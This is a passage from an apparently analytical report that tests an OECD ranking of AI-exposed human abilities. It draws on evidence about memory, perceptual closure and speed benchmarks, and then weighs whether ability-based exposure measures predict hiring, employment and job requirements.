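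The two sides are partly answering different questions. Xu and colleagues ask whether the model has changed, and they accept that a model with notes can do better than one without. An employer cares about the whole system and could test it as Asawa and colleagues did, by having the assistant draft new budgets with and without its notes. If the drafts are equally bad, the notes are only stored information. Once the 5% rule is in the standing instructions, the drafts improve, and the system has learned in the sense that matters to the employer.

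But somebody had to notice the lesson and foresee when it would apply. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* counts new information as really absorbed only if, among other requirements, the system brings it up even when it is only implicitly relevant. The assistant did not do this after one rejected budget, though a competent new employee would have.

### Which kinds of memory support the ranking

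Machines do well at most of O\*NET's examples of memorisation. A model with the text in its context window can give the number of a bus, repeat five names or recite a 300-word speech, and a file can store all of them for years. The model would also get full marks on the word pairs in a standard memory test. If memorisation means reproducing material on request, its high place in the OECD ranking is justified, although ordinary computers could already do much of this before the period the ranking covers. However, the evidence is mainly about text, and O\*NET's definition also includes pictures and procedures.

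The answer changes if the test forbids files, as the test GPT-5 failed did. A model with fixed weights has nothing to recall in a new session, while most people would still remember at least a few word pairs. Kyllonen leaves memory out of AI tests because people now have little need to memorise arbitrary strings, which makes this failure less important. That reasoning doesn't apply to the budget assistant, which has to use what happened last month without a reminder. The OECD's second-place ranking is far too high for that kind of memory.

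## Whether machines have matched perceptual closure and perceptual speed

Perceptual speed, speed of closure and flexibility of closure rank third to fifth in the OECD list, just below memorisation. Yet GPT-5 scored zero on the items in *A Definition of AGI* that most closely match them. The case for ranking these abilities high depends on how well machines recognise patterns, so it helps to know how they do it and which patterns they fail to recognise.

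### From templates to learned features

The simplest method is template matching. A program stores a picture of each thing it has to recognise, compares a new picture with every stored one pixel by pixel, and picks the stored picture that matches it at the most pixels. For example, the template for a lower-case "l" might be three identical rows of five pixels, each 0 0 1 0 0, where 1 means ink and 0 means paper.

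If somebody writes the same letter one pixel further to the right, it matches the template at only 9 of the 15 pixels, while a blank patch matches at 12. The program would therefore score blank paper as more like an "l" than the letter itself. Templates work well only where everything always appears in the same place and at the same size, as with the printed digits along the bottom of a cheque.

Many deep networks for images use convolution to detect small features wherever they occur. The network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the value of the pixel underneath and adds up the results. A filter for vertical strokes could have three identical rows with the weights −1, 2 and −1.

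This filter fits onto the patch in three positions. In the middle position the stroke lies under the three 2s, so the sum is 2 + 2 + 2, or 6. In the other two positions the stroke lies under a column of −1s, so the sum is −3.

| Patch | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke in the centre | −3 | 6 | −3 |
| Stroke one pixel further right | 0 | −3 | 6 |
| Central stroke with a gap in it | −2 | 4 | −2 |
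| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the letter moves, the 6 moves with it unchanged. A gap in the stroke lowers the 6 to 4, which is still a peak. The network then typically replaces negative sums with zero and passes the results to another layer, whose filters detect combinations of features. A tall stroke next to a loop, for example, may be a "b" or a "d". Later layers combine letters into words, or eyes and noses into faces.

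Training sets the weights automatically. It starts with random ones, shows the network a labelled example, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For example, if a weight of 0.5 multiplies an input of 1 and the output should have been 1, the error is 0.5. A rule that adds a tenth of the error times the input raises the weight to 0.55, so the next output is a little closer. Many newer networks cut the picture into small squares and learn which squares to combine, but they also learn their features from examples.

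### Messy handwriting and the first notes of a song

Two of O\*NET's examples of speed of closure, reading messy handwriting and recognising a song from its first few notes, suit this method well. A network trained on thousands of people's handwriting learns which differences in shape distinguish one letter from another and which are only the result of writing quickly.

How well a program recognises songs depends heavily on which features it compares. "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" begins C C G G A A G. A template of those notes fails if somebody sings the tune in another key, because every note changes. But the steps between the notes, counted in semitones, are 0, +7, 0, +2, 0, −2 in any key, so a program that compares steps can still recognise the tune.

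People also rely on some notes more than others to recognize a tune. In *Musical Features That Facilitate Melody Identification*, Schulkind, Posner and Rubin played familiar tunes one note at a time until listeners could name them. Listeners were most likely to identify a tune at a phrase boundary or on a strong beat. People can identify real recordings very quickly. In a 2010 experiment by Carol Krumhansl, people named both the artist and the title of popular songs from 0.4-second clips in more than a quarter of trials.

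Both tasks are easier for machines because there are plenty of complete, labelled examples to learn from and the answer comes from a known set, such as an alphabet or a catalogue of songs. O\*NET's definition, however, covers any scattered or incomplete information. Psychologists' closure tests are harder in this respect, because they remove most of the detail from a picture that could show almost anything.

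### The psychologists' tests, given to AI models

*Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced VisFactor, a benchmark made from 20 tests in the 1976 ETS kit. The paper has been updated with more models and now reports results for 39. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had the best overall score of these at 55.9%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 54.0%. A group of 31 university students answered a sample of the questions under the same rules and averaged 78.8%.

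The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the tests of closure, memory and perceptual speed. The students' score on the hidden figures test is calculated from their overall average.

| Test | What the test-taker does | Students | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gestalt completion | Names an object from scattered blotches | 55 | 5 | 15 |
| Concealed words | Reads a partly erased word | 77 | 6 | 12 |
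| Snowy pictures | Names an object obscured by specks | 75 | 13 | 17 |
| Hidden figures | Finds which shape a tangle of lines contains | about 64 | 25 | 16 |
| Hidden patterns | Says whether patterns contain a given shape | 57 | 70 | 81 |
| Copying | Says where a line ends when copied onto a grid | 98 | 91 | 81 |
| Shape memory | Recognises shapes and their positions | 93 | 84 | 88 |
| Map memory | Recognises pieces of maps | 98 | 58 | 96 |
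| Picture–number pairs | Recalls the number that went with a picture | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Identical pictures | Finds the picture that matches another | 92 | 40 | 47 |

The first three rows are tests of speed of closure, and the models do very badly on them. None of the 39 models scored above 25% on any of the three. The next three rows are tests of flexibility of closure, where the models come close to the students on copying and beat them at hidden patterns. Treating "perceptual closure" as one ability would hide this difference. Models seem to do much better when they are told which shape to look for.

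The difference has also grown. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's scores rose from 19% to 70% for hidden patterns and from 25% to 91% for copying, but none of its three scores for speed of closure rose.

GPT-5.5's scores also depend on the drawings. Yuan and colleagues wrote programs that generate new questions of the same kinds. GPT-5.5 read 44% of the new concealed words at the normal setting, compared with 6% of the originals, probably because the new ones are common words with simpler damage. It found 94% of hidden figures when the grid was small, 25% at the normal size and 6% when it was large. These results show what makes closure hard for the model, but they can't show whether it matches people, because no students took the generated tests.

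Some of the errors look like failures to see small details. When part of the word "women" was missing, models misread the "w" as a "v" and the "n" as an "r" because they overlooked the small surviving marks that distinguish those letters. In the copying test, GPT-4o answered every question correctly when given the lines as coordinates, but only 6% when it had to read them from the picture.

In the visual memory tests, as in the digit-span tests, the models still had access to the material while they answered. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71% on remembering where buildings stood on a map, compared with 93% for the students.

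### Fragments, silhouettes and hidden animals

In a laboratory experiment, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) controlled more precisely how much of each object was missing. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* describes how they broke the outlines of everyday objects into dots or short dashes and removed some of these pieces. Fifty people saw each picture for 0.2 seconds and chose from 12 kinds of object, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

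The researchers fitted a curve to people's results:

accuracy = 0.29 × ln(*x*) − 0.51

Here *x* is the percentage of fragments left. The curve for people gives 0.52 with 35% of the fragments, meaning they were right about half the time, and 0.83 with all of them. The curve for image networks used without further training gives only 0.11 and 0.15. For networks whose final step the researchers trained on 120 fragmented pictures, the curve reaches 0.44 with every fragment present, still far below the 0.83 for people.

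GPT-4o was an exception, with results close to those of people. Across 1,038 networks, training set size had a correlation of 0.81 with performance, and the type of network mattered much less. This supports the view that machines will achieve closure with more training examples. But GPT-4o chose from 12 options, while the ETS tests require people and models to produce their own answers. GPT-4o named only 15% of the objects in the ETS Gestalt completion test.

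Silhouettes are easier still, because the outline is complete and only the inside is missing. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) compared 45 models with ten people from an earlier experiment, and 34 of the models named silhouettes more accurately than the people did. Only four of those 34 made errors on the same pictures as people about as consistently as people do with one another. Accuracy is what counts for most purposes, but the pattern of errors matters when someone uses a model to predict what people will see, for example to check whether a road sign is legible.

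Vision researchers often use two-tone pictures, in which every pixel is either black or white. *MooneyMaker* (2026), which describes a program for making them, notes that people often can't recognise the object at first because its texture and many of its edges are missing. *GestaltBench*, a benchmark published in November 2026, includes two-tone pictures and several stranger ones. Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed 11 models more than 3,600 images and gave a sample to seven people.

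| Image | People (%) | Models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of an animal | Not tested | 74–81 |
| Animal in sparse black-and-white outline | 71 | 54–88 |
| Writing with some strokes covered | 63 | 0–78 |
| Animal made of typed symbols | 69 | 0–47 |
| Figure in a field of coloured dots | 66 | 3–47 |
| Word hidden in a scene | 83 | 1–8 |
| Animal hidden in a scene | 80 | 1–5 |

Six models recognised animals more often from sparse outlines than from clear photographs, perhaps because the outlines removed distracting texture. They almost always failed to recognise an animal that an artist had hidden in a picture of something else, such as a landscape whose hills also form a cat. They usually described the landscape correctly but missed the animal.

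People had some advantages over the models. Pu and colleagues discarded pictures in which human checkers couldn't find the target. A person can also squint or step back from the screen, while the models had no tools to blur or shrink a picture and had to answer in one short reply. The sample of seven people was also small. But none of this plausibly explains a gap between 80% and 5%.

Newer models did not do consistently better. GPT-4o averaged 22% over the 12 kinds of puzzle and GPT-5.5 averaged 16%, largely because the newer model could no longer recognise animals made of typed symbols. The larger training sets and better reasoning of recent years have therefore not been enough to solve these puzzles. Pu and colleagues suggest using such pictures to keep automated programs off websites. In a small trial, people passed 66% of the challenges and three models passed 21%, so the check would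 also block people about a third of the time.

### Easy questions, asked many times

The best evidence of how models cope with ordinary pictures comes from Google DeepMind's exam of 544 simple questions, described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The exam has 136 original questions and three close variants of each. One question shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The exam includes an original question only if at least three of four people solved it and at least one of a set of earlier models failed it.

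Each model answered every question six times without tools. Kelly and colleagues used the results to calculate how often a model would get 16 answers in a row right, four for each version of a question. These are the five best models.

| Model | Single try (%) | All 16 right (%) | All 16 right, mathematics (%) | All 16 right, vision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 98.3 | 90.2 |
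| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 96.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 97.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 92.5 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 97.5 | 69.9 |

An AI model sorted the wrong answers from all 18 models and attributed 73% of them to mistakes in visual perception. A second model attributed 72%. The most common of these mistakes were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting. In 16% of the cases where a model failed a question, the error involved closure directly, because it concerned something partly hidden or overlapping, such as one key in a bunch.

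More reasoning helped much less with pictures than with symbols. When Kelly and colleagues turned Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort down from high to low, its score for 16 right answers in mathematics fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while in vision it fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. GPT-4o's results on the copying test suggest that this is because thinking longer doesn't help a model that has misread where a line goes.

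*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found a similar pattern in questions that call for intuition about a picture. Of 8,573 failures, 53% came from misperceiving something visible and only 5% from abstract reasoning. People in the Google study, by contrast, did best on the visual questions and worst on mathematics and logic, as Moravec's paradox would predict.

Nobody knows whether people are more reliable than the best models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra at 92.4%, because Kelly and colleagues didn't ask anyone to answer repeatedly. A single person got 90.8% of the 136 original questions right, which is below every model in the table. If each answer had an independent 90.8% chance of being right, a person would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because real mistakes cluster on particular questions.

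Models do much worse on a harder collection, *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which includes only visual questions that three people had all answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra came first of eight models but solved only 65.6% of the 2,876 questions, even with three tries at each. It solved 83.4% of the questions about telling similar things apart but 27.5% of those about counting. The gap between people and models is partly a product of the selection, because Su and colleagues also removed questions that models could already answer reliably. The results show that models still fail some questions that are easy for people, but not how often a user would meet one.

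### Perceptual speed

GPT-5.5 scored 40% on the identical-pictures test, a standard measure of perceptual speed, while the students scored 92%. VisFactor's scoring makes that gap look larger than it is. To prevent lucky guesses, Yuan and colleagues split each question into five, asking whether each candidate picture matches, and gave credit only if all five answers were right. A model that gets 83% of the individual comparisons right would score 0.83⁵, or 39%. By the same calculation, the students got about 98% of the comparisons right.

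The calculation suggests that the models compare pictures fairly well but make too many mistakes, and that the scoring magnifies the effect of those mistakes. Yuan and colleagues instead regard middling scores on such an easy task as a sign that models lack genuine reasoning, since a person would either get nearly everything right or not understand the task at all.

The models make more mistakes with images that are hard to put into words. In the picture–number test, GPT-4.1 gave the right number 93% of the time with 80 pictures of familiar objects, but only 33% with 80 patterns of lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 86% to 10%. Odd pictures, such as a horse on the moon, caused no trouble because they are easy to describe. A person with the whole page in view could match the line patterns, though it would be tedious.

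VisFactor measures only accuracy, however, and perceptual speed also includes how quickly the comparison is made. A program built to compare images is extremely fast. Suppose a camera takes a million-pixel picture of a circuit board. Subtracting a stored picture from the new one and checking each difference takes about two operations per pixel. A cheap processor that carries out a billion simple operations a second would finish in about two thousandths of a second, faster than anyone could inspect the board. But this is template matching, so it works only if every board arrives in the same position and under the same light.

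General models are much slower, and by very different amounts. Kelly and colleagues found that, at their highest settings, GPT-6.2 Astra used an average of 204 reasoning tokens per question and Gemini 4 Neon used 9,852, though companies count tokens slightly differently. At 100 tokens a second, GPT-6.2 Astra would reason for about two seconds and Gemini 4 Neon for more than a minute and a half. People took a median of one minute over the visual questions.

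Much of the long pause was unnecessary, since Gemini 4 Neon was just as reliable at its low setting, where it used only 787 tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra did benefit from reasoning, but it still got 94.9% of questions right on a single try with an average of only 14 tokens. At the same assumed rate, 14 tokens of reasoning take about a seventh of a second, plus whatever time the model needs to process the picture. So a general model can probably be both faster and more accurate than a person on simple questions.

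These timings are a weak measure of perceptual speed because the questions involve reading, counting and judging positions as well as comparing. A fair test would time people and machines on the same matching task, which neither Yuan and colleagues nor Kelly and colleagues did.

### One system or several

An electronics factory can buy separate programs to compare circuit boards, check serial numbers and read handwritten labels. If matching people at perceptual speed only requires getting the comparisons done, even with a different program for each task, then machines have done so wherever the material is clean and predictable, and the OECD is right to rank the ability high. Comparing items with a template is of little use when no two look alike, as with fruit or worn machine parts.

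Machines compare less well with people if one system has to do every task. A new inspector can compare boards in the morning and labels in the afternoon after a few minutes' explanation. General models can switch tasks as easily, but those that have taken the identical-pictures test scored well below students. The distinction between general and specialised systems is less clear when a model can use tools, since it could write a short program to subtract one picture from another. Neither VisFactor nor Humanity's First Exam allowed such tools, so their results may understate what a firm could achieve with the same model.

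Combining systems helps less with speed of closure. Nobody can write a short program that recognizes a dog in a few blotches, and even the image networks that Lonnqvist and colleagues had adapted to fragments fell well short of people. Models match people on some kinds of incomplete picture, including silhouettes and sparse outlines, but fail when information is missing in less familiar ways. Coping with such pictures is much of what the ability is for. On present evidence, fourth place is too high for speed of closure. The fifth place given to flexibility of closure is easier to justify, at least for simple shapes.

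The tests don't show whether evolution or data matters more for closure. Models trained on enormous collections of images do poorly on blotches and hidden animals, which people find fairly easy, and this suggests that evolution matters more. But the link between training data and performance on fragments suggests that data does. Yuan and colleagues' generator could help settle this, because it can produce any number of damaged words and pictures with answers. If a model trained on those also learned to recognise objects broken up in a completely different way, the main obstacle would have been a shortage of suitable examples. If it improved only on the generator's own puzzles, it would not have learned closure in general.

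## Whether rankings of abilities predict automation

To predict automation from a ranking of abilities, a forecaster has to turn scores for abilities into scores for occupations, then show that work changes in the occupations that score highest. An airport can't work out how many baggage screeners it will need just from knowing that AI models find simple shapes in a tangle of lines but fail to name a fragmented picture. Researchers have often done the first step, but they have checked the results against hiring and employment much less often, and mostly with measures that don't start from abilities.

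### From abilities to occupations

The usual method is a weighted average. Felten and colleagues calculate an occupation's exposure from all 52 O\*NET abilities:

exposure = (*A*₁ × *w*₁ + *A*₂ × *w*₂ + … + *A*₅₂ × *w*₅₂) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*₅₂)

Here *A* is an ability's own exposure, from 0 to 10, and *w* is its weight in the occupation. The weight combines O\*NET's two ratings, each divided by its maximum:

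*w* = (importance ÷ 5) × (level ÷ 7)

For chief executives, O\*NET rates oral comprehension at 4.5 for importance and 4.88 for level, which gives a weight of 0.63. Static strength has the lowest possible rating on both scales, so its weight is zero.

Suppose a job needs only two abilities, with exposures of 8 and 2 and weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Its exposure score is 8 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8, or 3.2. If the first ability's exposure rises to 10, the maximum, the job's score rises to 3.6, but the employer still needs a person for the second ability. Like Lassébie and Quintini's averages, the score does not show this bottleneck.

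Lassébie and Quintini found that even in the occupations most at risk of automation, only 18–27% of the required skills and abilities were highly automatable.

How a forecaster combines the parts of a job can matter more than how they judge each part. Arntz and co-authors combined the occupation scores behind Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate with a survey of the tasks that individual workers do. They put only 9% of jobs across OECD countries at high risk, according to Epoch AI's review of research on predicting automation.

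In Felten and colleagues' results, the same ranking of abilities placed some occupations very differently depending on how exposure was calculated. They divide each occupation's score by the total weight of its abilities because some occupations need many more abilities than others. This division moved physicists from fourth most exposed to 61st and surgeons from third to 387th. Surgeons ended up near the middle because they also rely on physical and psychomotor abilities that have little to do with AI software.

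Cognitive abilities make up 80% of the requirements for both accountants and mathematical technicians, yet accountants are more exposed to AI than 99% of occupations and the technicians more than only 68%. The ranking of the cognitive abilities explains little of this gap, which Felten and colleagues trace to the other 20% of requirements. For accountants, these are almost entirely sensory abilities, such as near vision, while for the technicians nearly half are physical and psychomotor.

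### How far the measures agree

If exposure were a single, well-defined property of an occupation, different measures of it should pick out roughly the same occupations. Epoch AI compared three measures designed for AI: an early version of Felten and colleagues' ability-based scores, Webb's comparison of patents with job descriptions, and "suitability for machine learning", for which Brynjolfsson and co-authors had people rate work activities on 23 criteria.

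The two most closely correlated measures, the ability-based scores and suitability for machine learning, shared 8% of their variance (r ≈ 0.28). Predicting one from the other would reduce the typical error by only about 4% compared with giving every occupation the average score. The other pairs showed no correlation.

Schaal found a still weak correlation of 0.31 between Webb's measure and a later version of the ability-based one. Schaal's own index correlated at 0.72 with a measure by Eloundou and co-authors, who asked whether a language model could at least halve the time each O\*NET task takes. But that index correlated negatively with three older measures: Frey and Osborne's, Felten and colleagues', and suitability for machine learning. Schaal takes the high correlation as support for using language models as raters, but this support is weaker than it looks because both indices use language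 models to rate the same tasks and could share the same mistakes.

Different language models can give different ratings of how exposed occupations are to AI. *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), by Michelle Yin of Northwestern University, describes a test in which Yin and co-authors gave GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 the same task descriptions. The share of occupations rated as having high direct exposure ranged from 14% to 51% across the models. When the researchers linked the ratings to local employment data, one model's ratings predicted job losses and another's predicted job gains.

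*Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the ILO, the United Nations' labour agency, reports that the jobs considered threatened have changed. Earlier measures of computerisation pointed to lower-paid workers in repetitive jobs, while newer measures based on what AI can do point to analytical, administrative and managerial work.

Measures can also give similar results for occupations but different results for abilities. *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026) scores about 120 abilities, skills and areas of knowledge in two ways. One uses the results of 383 AI benchmarks, which a program matched to O\*NET definitions with similar wording. The other counts AI research and news items about each capability.

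| | AI benchmark results | AI research and news |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed capabilities | Deductive reasoning, oral comprehension, speech recognition | Stamina, speech clarity, originality |
| Most exposed occupations | Mathematicians, statisticians, university mathematics teachers | Mathematicians, financial quantitative analysts, statisticians |
| Least exposed occupation | Textile pressers | Textile pressers |

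The two measures correlated at only 0.24 for single capabilities within occupations, but at 0.79 for whole occupations. Averaging cancels many of the differences, and both measures use the same O\*NET importance ratings, which probably makes them more similar. A list headed by stamina can therefore produce nearly the same top occupations as one headed by deductive reasoning. This supports the doubt about the OECD ranking, which could pass its checks on occupations even if it had the abilities in the wrong order.

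### Hiring and employment before ChatGPT

Few measures start from abilities. Of the 19 studies that Putka and colleagues reviewed for O\*NET, 11 start from tasks, four from job advertisements and four from abilities, skills or knowledge. Two of those last four, by the accounting firm PwC and by Fossen and Sorgner, reuse Felten and colleagues' scores. Another matches 13,000 AI tools to more than 32,000 skills, but Putka and colleagues could not tell where its list of skills came from. Research on whether ability rankings predict automation is therefore mostly about Felten and colleagues' ranking.

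That ranking has passed one test, a study of job advertisements by Acemoglu and co-authors that Epoch AI describes. Companies with more work exposed to AI advertised more AI jobs and fewer of the exposed jobs. The result held when exposure was measured by abilities or by Webb's patent-based method, but was less robust when it was measured by suitability for machine learning. However, the ability-based and patent-based measures identify largely different occupations as exposed. Each may capture a different part of AI's effect, or both may reflect something else about companies that hire AI specialists. Either way, the study doesn't show that the abilities are in the right order.

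The effect didn't appear in the economy as a whole. Green reviewed studies comparing countries or local labour markets and concluded that none had found a statistically significant fall in employment due to AI. Over the previous decade, highly skilled workers had gained jobs relative to others, although they were more exposed to AI. Green warned that effects might take time, since few firms had adopted AI and many preferred to let staff retire or leave rather than dismiss them. The evidence also predated the spread of generative AI.

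*AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2025) tests several exposure scores against 2010–20 records from US state unemployment insurance offices. Individual scores did not predict unemployment, but a combination of them explained an additional 18% of the variation in unemployment risk after accounting for education, skills, season and region. That improvement is substantial, but it does not show that any single score is a good ranking, because the statistical model can give each score whatever weight best fits the data, and the scores may also carry information about jobs that is unrelated to AI.

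Other researchers have used O\*NET's Degree of Automation ratings, in which workers and occupational experts report how automated a job is. Epoch AI reports that Frey and Osborne's measure and suitability for machine learning were both associated with increases in these ratings. The association disappeared when researchers controlled for simple job characteristics, such as whether equipment sets the pace of work, so the measures may have reflected the presence of conveyor belts and industrial robots. One study found that reported automation was flat or falling, perhaps because people stop thinking of familiar technology as automation. These findings don't directly test a ranking of abilities, because suitability for machine learning is a rating of activities and most of Frey and Osborne's variables are not O\*NET abilities.

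The clearest early case of AI replacing paid work is in translation. Google introduced AI translation for different language pairs at different times in 2016 and 2017, so Yilmaz and co-authors could compare the pairs. Epoch AI reports that the value of online translation jobs fell by about 30% for pairs with the new system, relative to the others. The fall was concentrated in routine translation, and work that involved creatively adapting a text for another audience did not decline.

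The OECD ranking gave no indication of this, because it places written comprehension and written expression low. The two kinds of translation also fared differently despite drawing on much the same verbal abilities, so the difference would have been hard to predict even from a perfect ranking of abilities.

### Evidence since ChatGPT

Eckhardt and Goldschlag wrote *AI and Jobs* for the Economic Innovation Group, an American policy organisation. They looked for effects in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey that provides the official US unemployment rate. They mainly used Felten and colleagues' ability-based measure, and repeated the analysis with four other measures. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, used the same survey but had language models estimate what percentage of each task AI could do.

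Schaal describes two further studies that focus on people early in their careers, one by Brynjolfsson and co-authors and the other by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum. Both use the task-based index from Eloundou and co-authors.

| Study | Exposure measure starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eckhardt and Goldschlag, main analysis | Abilities | From 2022 to early 2025, unemployment rose 0.30 points among the most exposed fifth and 0.94 among the least exposed |
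| Eckhardt and Goldschlag, two of the other measures | Tasks, rated by language models | Unemployment rose 0.2–0.3 points more among the most exposed than among everyone else |
| Dominski and Lee | Tasks, rated by language models | Between the winters of 2022–23 and 2024–25, more exposure went with lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours |
| Brynjolfsson and co-authors | Tasks | Early-career employment in the most exposed occupations fell 13% relative to other workers |
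| Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum | Tasks, plus job advertisements | Firms that adopted AI cut early-career hiring by 22% from 2023 |

The only ability-based result in the table shows no harm to exposed workers, while every task-based result shows some. This is fairly good evidence that the choice of measure affects the answer, but weaker evidence that the task-based measures are right. A language model's training text may include reports about which jobs were in trouble, so its ratings may partly repeat the outcome that researchers want to predict. Eckhardt and Goldschlag also found broadly similar trends with all five measures, and the differences of 0.2–0.3 points are small.

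The main analysis has weaknesses too. Highly exposed workers are better paid and better educated and already had lower unemployment, so a slowdown that hit less educated workers harder could hide an effect of AI. Felten and colleagues' scores are also fixed, whereas Dominski and Lee estimated exposure at five stages of AI development. For customer service representatives, estimated exposure rose from about 50% with early language models to more than 80% with models that can reason step by step. Dominski and Lee then compared changes in exposure with changes in employment, which is a better way to detect the effect of a fast-changing technology.

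Dominski and Lee's approach depends on the ratings, which they say were similar whichever language model they used. Yin found that ratings differed between models, but tested a different set of models on a different question. Until somebody explains the disagreement, the direction of Dominski and Lee's result deserves more confidence than its size. The Current Population Survey also wasn't designed to represent individual occupations, so Dominski and Lee had to leave out occupations with few respondents.

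The conflicting findings on young workers may partly come from how the survey records unemployment. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that unemployment had risen gradually among recent graduates whether or not they were exposed to AI. But the survey assigns unemployed people to their last job. A graduate who waited tables at university and now can't find work as a programmer counts as an unemployed waiter, in an occupation with little exposure. If firms have stopped hiring beginners but kept their existing staff, the damage would show up in employment and hiring, which the two early-career studies measured, and much less in unemployment among exposed occupations.

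Schaal reports that beginners may suffer first because experienced workers have more tacit knowledge, which is harder to hand over to AI. The decline that Brynjolfsson and co-authors found was larger where people use AI to automate work than where they use it as an aid. This explanation fits an earlier experiment in which, according to Epoch AI, an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support agents by 14% on average, mostly by bringing inexperienced agents closer to the standard of the best. Employers may need fewer beginners if each one does more, but they might also hire more because beginners now need less training.

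Eckhardt and Goldschlag also found that the most exposed workers were not leaving the labour force in greater numbers, and that they were less likely than in 2018 to move to less exposed occupations. Employment had stopped growing in publishing and in data processing, where more than a third of businesses used AI. But both industries had hired heavily after the pandemic and may simply have overexpanded.

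### What jobs require of people

Employment figures can't show whether a particular ability has become less necessary. Cantarella and colleagues come closest to testing this by tracking O\*NET's ratings of each ability, skill and area of knowledge from 2011 to 2025. For each occupation, they multiply a capability's required level by its importance and calculate how much the product changed.

Cantarella and colleagues found that, within occupations, requirements for capabilities more exposed to AI rose relative to requirements for less exposed ones. An exposure score 0.25 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with a relative increase of about half a percentage point. If AI were taking over these capabilities, jobs should require less of them from people. The researchers conclude that AI raises the value of the human capabilities that complement it.

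For whole occupations, the relationship was reversed. If an occupation's exposure was 0.25 higher, its total requirements fell by an additional 3.5 percentage points on the benchmark-based measure, or 6.5 on the measure based on research and news. Cantarella and colleagues describe this as jobs narrowing around fewer capabilities.

The two results are compatible because the first compares abilities within each job. Suppose a job's requirement for deductive reasoning stays at 60 while its requirement for memorisation falls from 50 to 40. Deductive reasoning has risen relative to memorisation, but the total has fallen from 110 to 100. A positive result within occupations therefore doesn't prove that employers now want more of the exposed abilities. Requirements declined widely over the period, so some of the apparent gains may only be smaller losses. A job's total can also fall without the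 job becoming narrower, since every requirement could have fallen a little.

The result within occupations also depends on the importance ratings. When Cantarella and colleagues used only the required level as the outcome, the effect of benchmark-based exposure shrank by more than half, and the other measure no longer showed a clear relationship. Their benchmark results cover only 2023–25, while the changes in requirements go back to 2011, so some of those changes happened before the AI systems that might explain them existed.

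Even so, the study is a useful warning against reading an exposure ranking as a list of abilities that people can stop learning. Over these 14 years, the need at work for abilities near the top of the ranking did not fall faster than the need for the others, and it may have risen.

### Why a correct ranking can still miss

Putka and colleagues propose that O\*NET publish 16 indices of AI's impact, covering knowledge, skills, tasks and overall job performance. They do not propose one for abilities. In their model, abilities affect job performance largely by helping people acquire the knowledge and skills a job needs, so an index of abilities would add little to one that measures the knowledge and skills directly. Ackerman's objection to testing a machine's potential supports the same conclusion.

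AI can help with one task and hurt performance on another, even when both seem to need the same abilities. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which GPT-4 made management consultants 25% faster at developing new products and raised the quality of their work by more than 40%. But it reduced their rate of correct answers by 19% on a business problem that required them to combine figures with interviews. Both tasks require reasoning and written comprehension, so no single score for either ability could have predicted both results.

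Even if a perfect ranking showed exactly when AI would match people at every ability, cost could still delay automation. A firm has to buy the system, connect it to the firm's records and check the system's work, and a small firm may never recover the expense. Eckhardt and Goldschlag report that only about 9% of American businesses told the Census Bureau in mid-2025 that they used AI to produce goods or services, up from 5% a year and a half earlier.

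Law and custom can keep people in jobs that machines could do. Judges have the sixth-highest exposure in Felten and colleagues' list of occupations, but a court can't replace a judge with a program just because the program reasons well. Genetic counsellors, who are first on the list, explain inherited risks to worried families, many of whom may want to hear the news from a person. Rankings of abilities don't account for this, although the rating scheme for suitability for machine learning includes a question about whether it matters that a result comes from a human.

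Firms also reorganise work, so the person who loses a job may not be the one whose abilities AI has matched. Eckhardt and Goldschlag imagine a firm with one highly skilled worker and two less skilled ones. AI takes over a third of the skilled worker's tasks. The firm fills the freed time with some of the other workers' tasks, then dismisses one of the less skilled workers. An exposure measure would have identified the skilled worker as exposed, even though AI led to someone else's dismissal.

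The opposite can happen when a job involves more than its formal tasks. Putka and colleagues point out that most measures leave out what psychologists call contextual performance, behaviour outside a worker's formal tasks that helps the organisation function, such as covering for a sick colleague. They expect AI to affect this behaviour much less than formal tasks and suspect that existing research overstates how much of a job AI can automate.

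Demand may matter most. Suppose that filling an order in Green's warehouse takes six minutes of picking and four of packing, and that using AI to bring the shelves to the worker cuts picking to one minute. Each order then takes five minutes of work instead of ten. If the number of orders stays the same, the warehouse needs half as many hours of work. If it cuts its prices and orders double, it needs as many hours as before, but the packers' hours double while the pickers' fall by two-thirds.

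How much orders grow depends on how much of the saving the firm passes on to customers and how strongly they respond to lower prices. The new system also creates work for the people who monitor and maintain it. A forecaster who knew exactly when AI would take over each part of the picking could have predicted the fall in pickers' time per order, but not whether the warehouse would employ fewer people.
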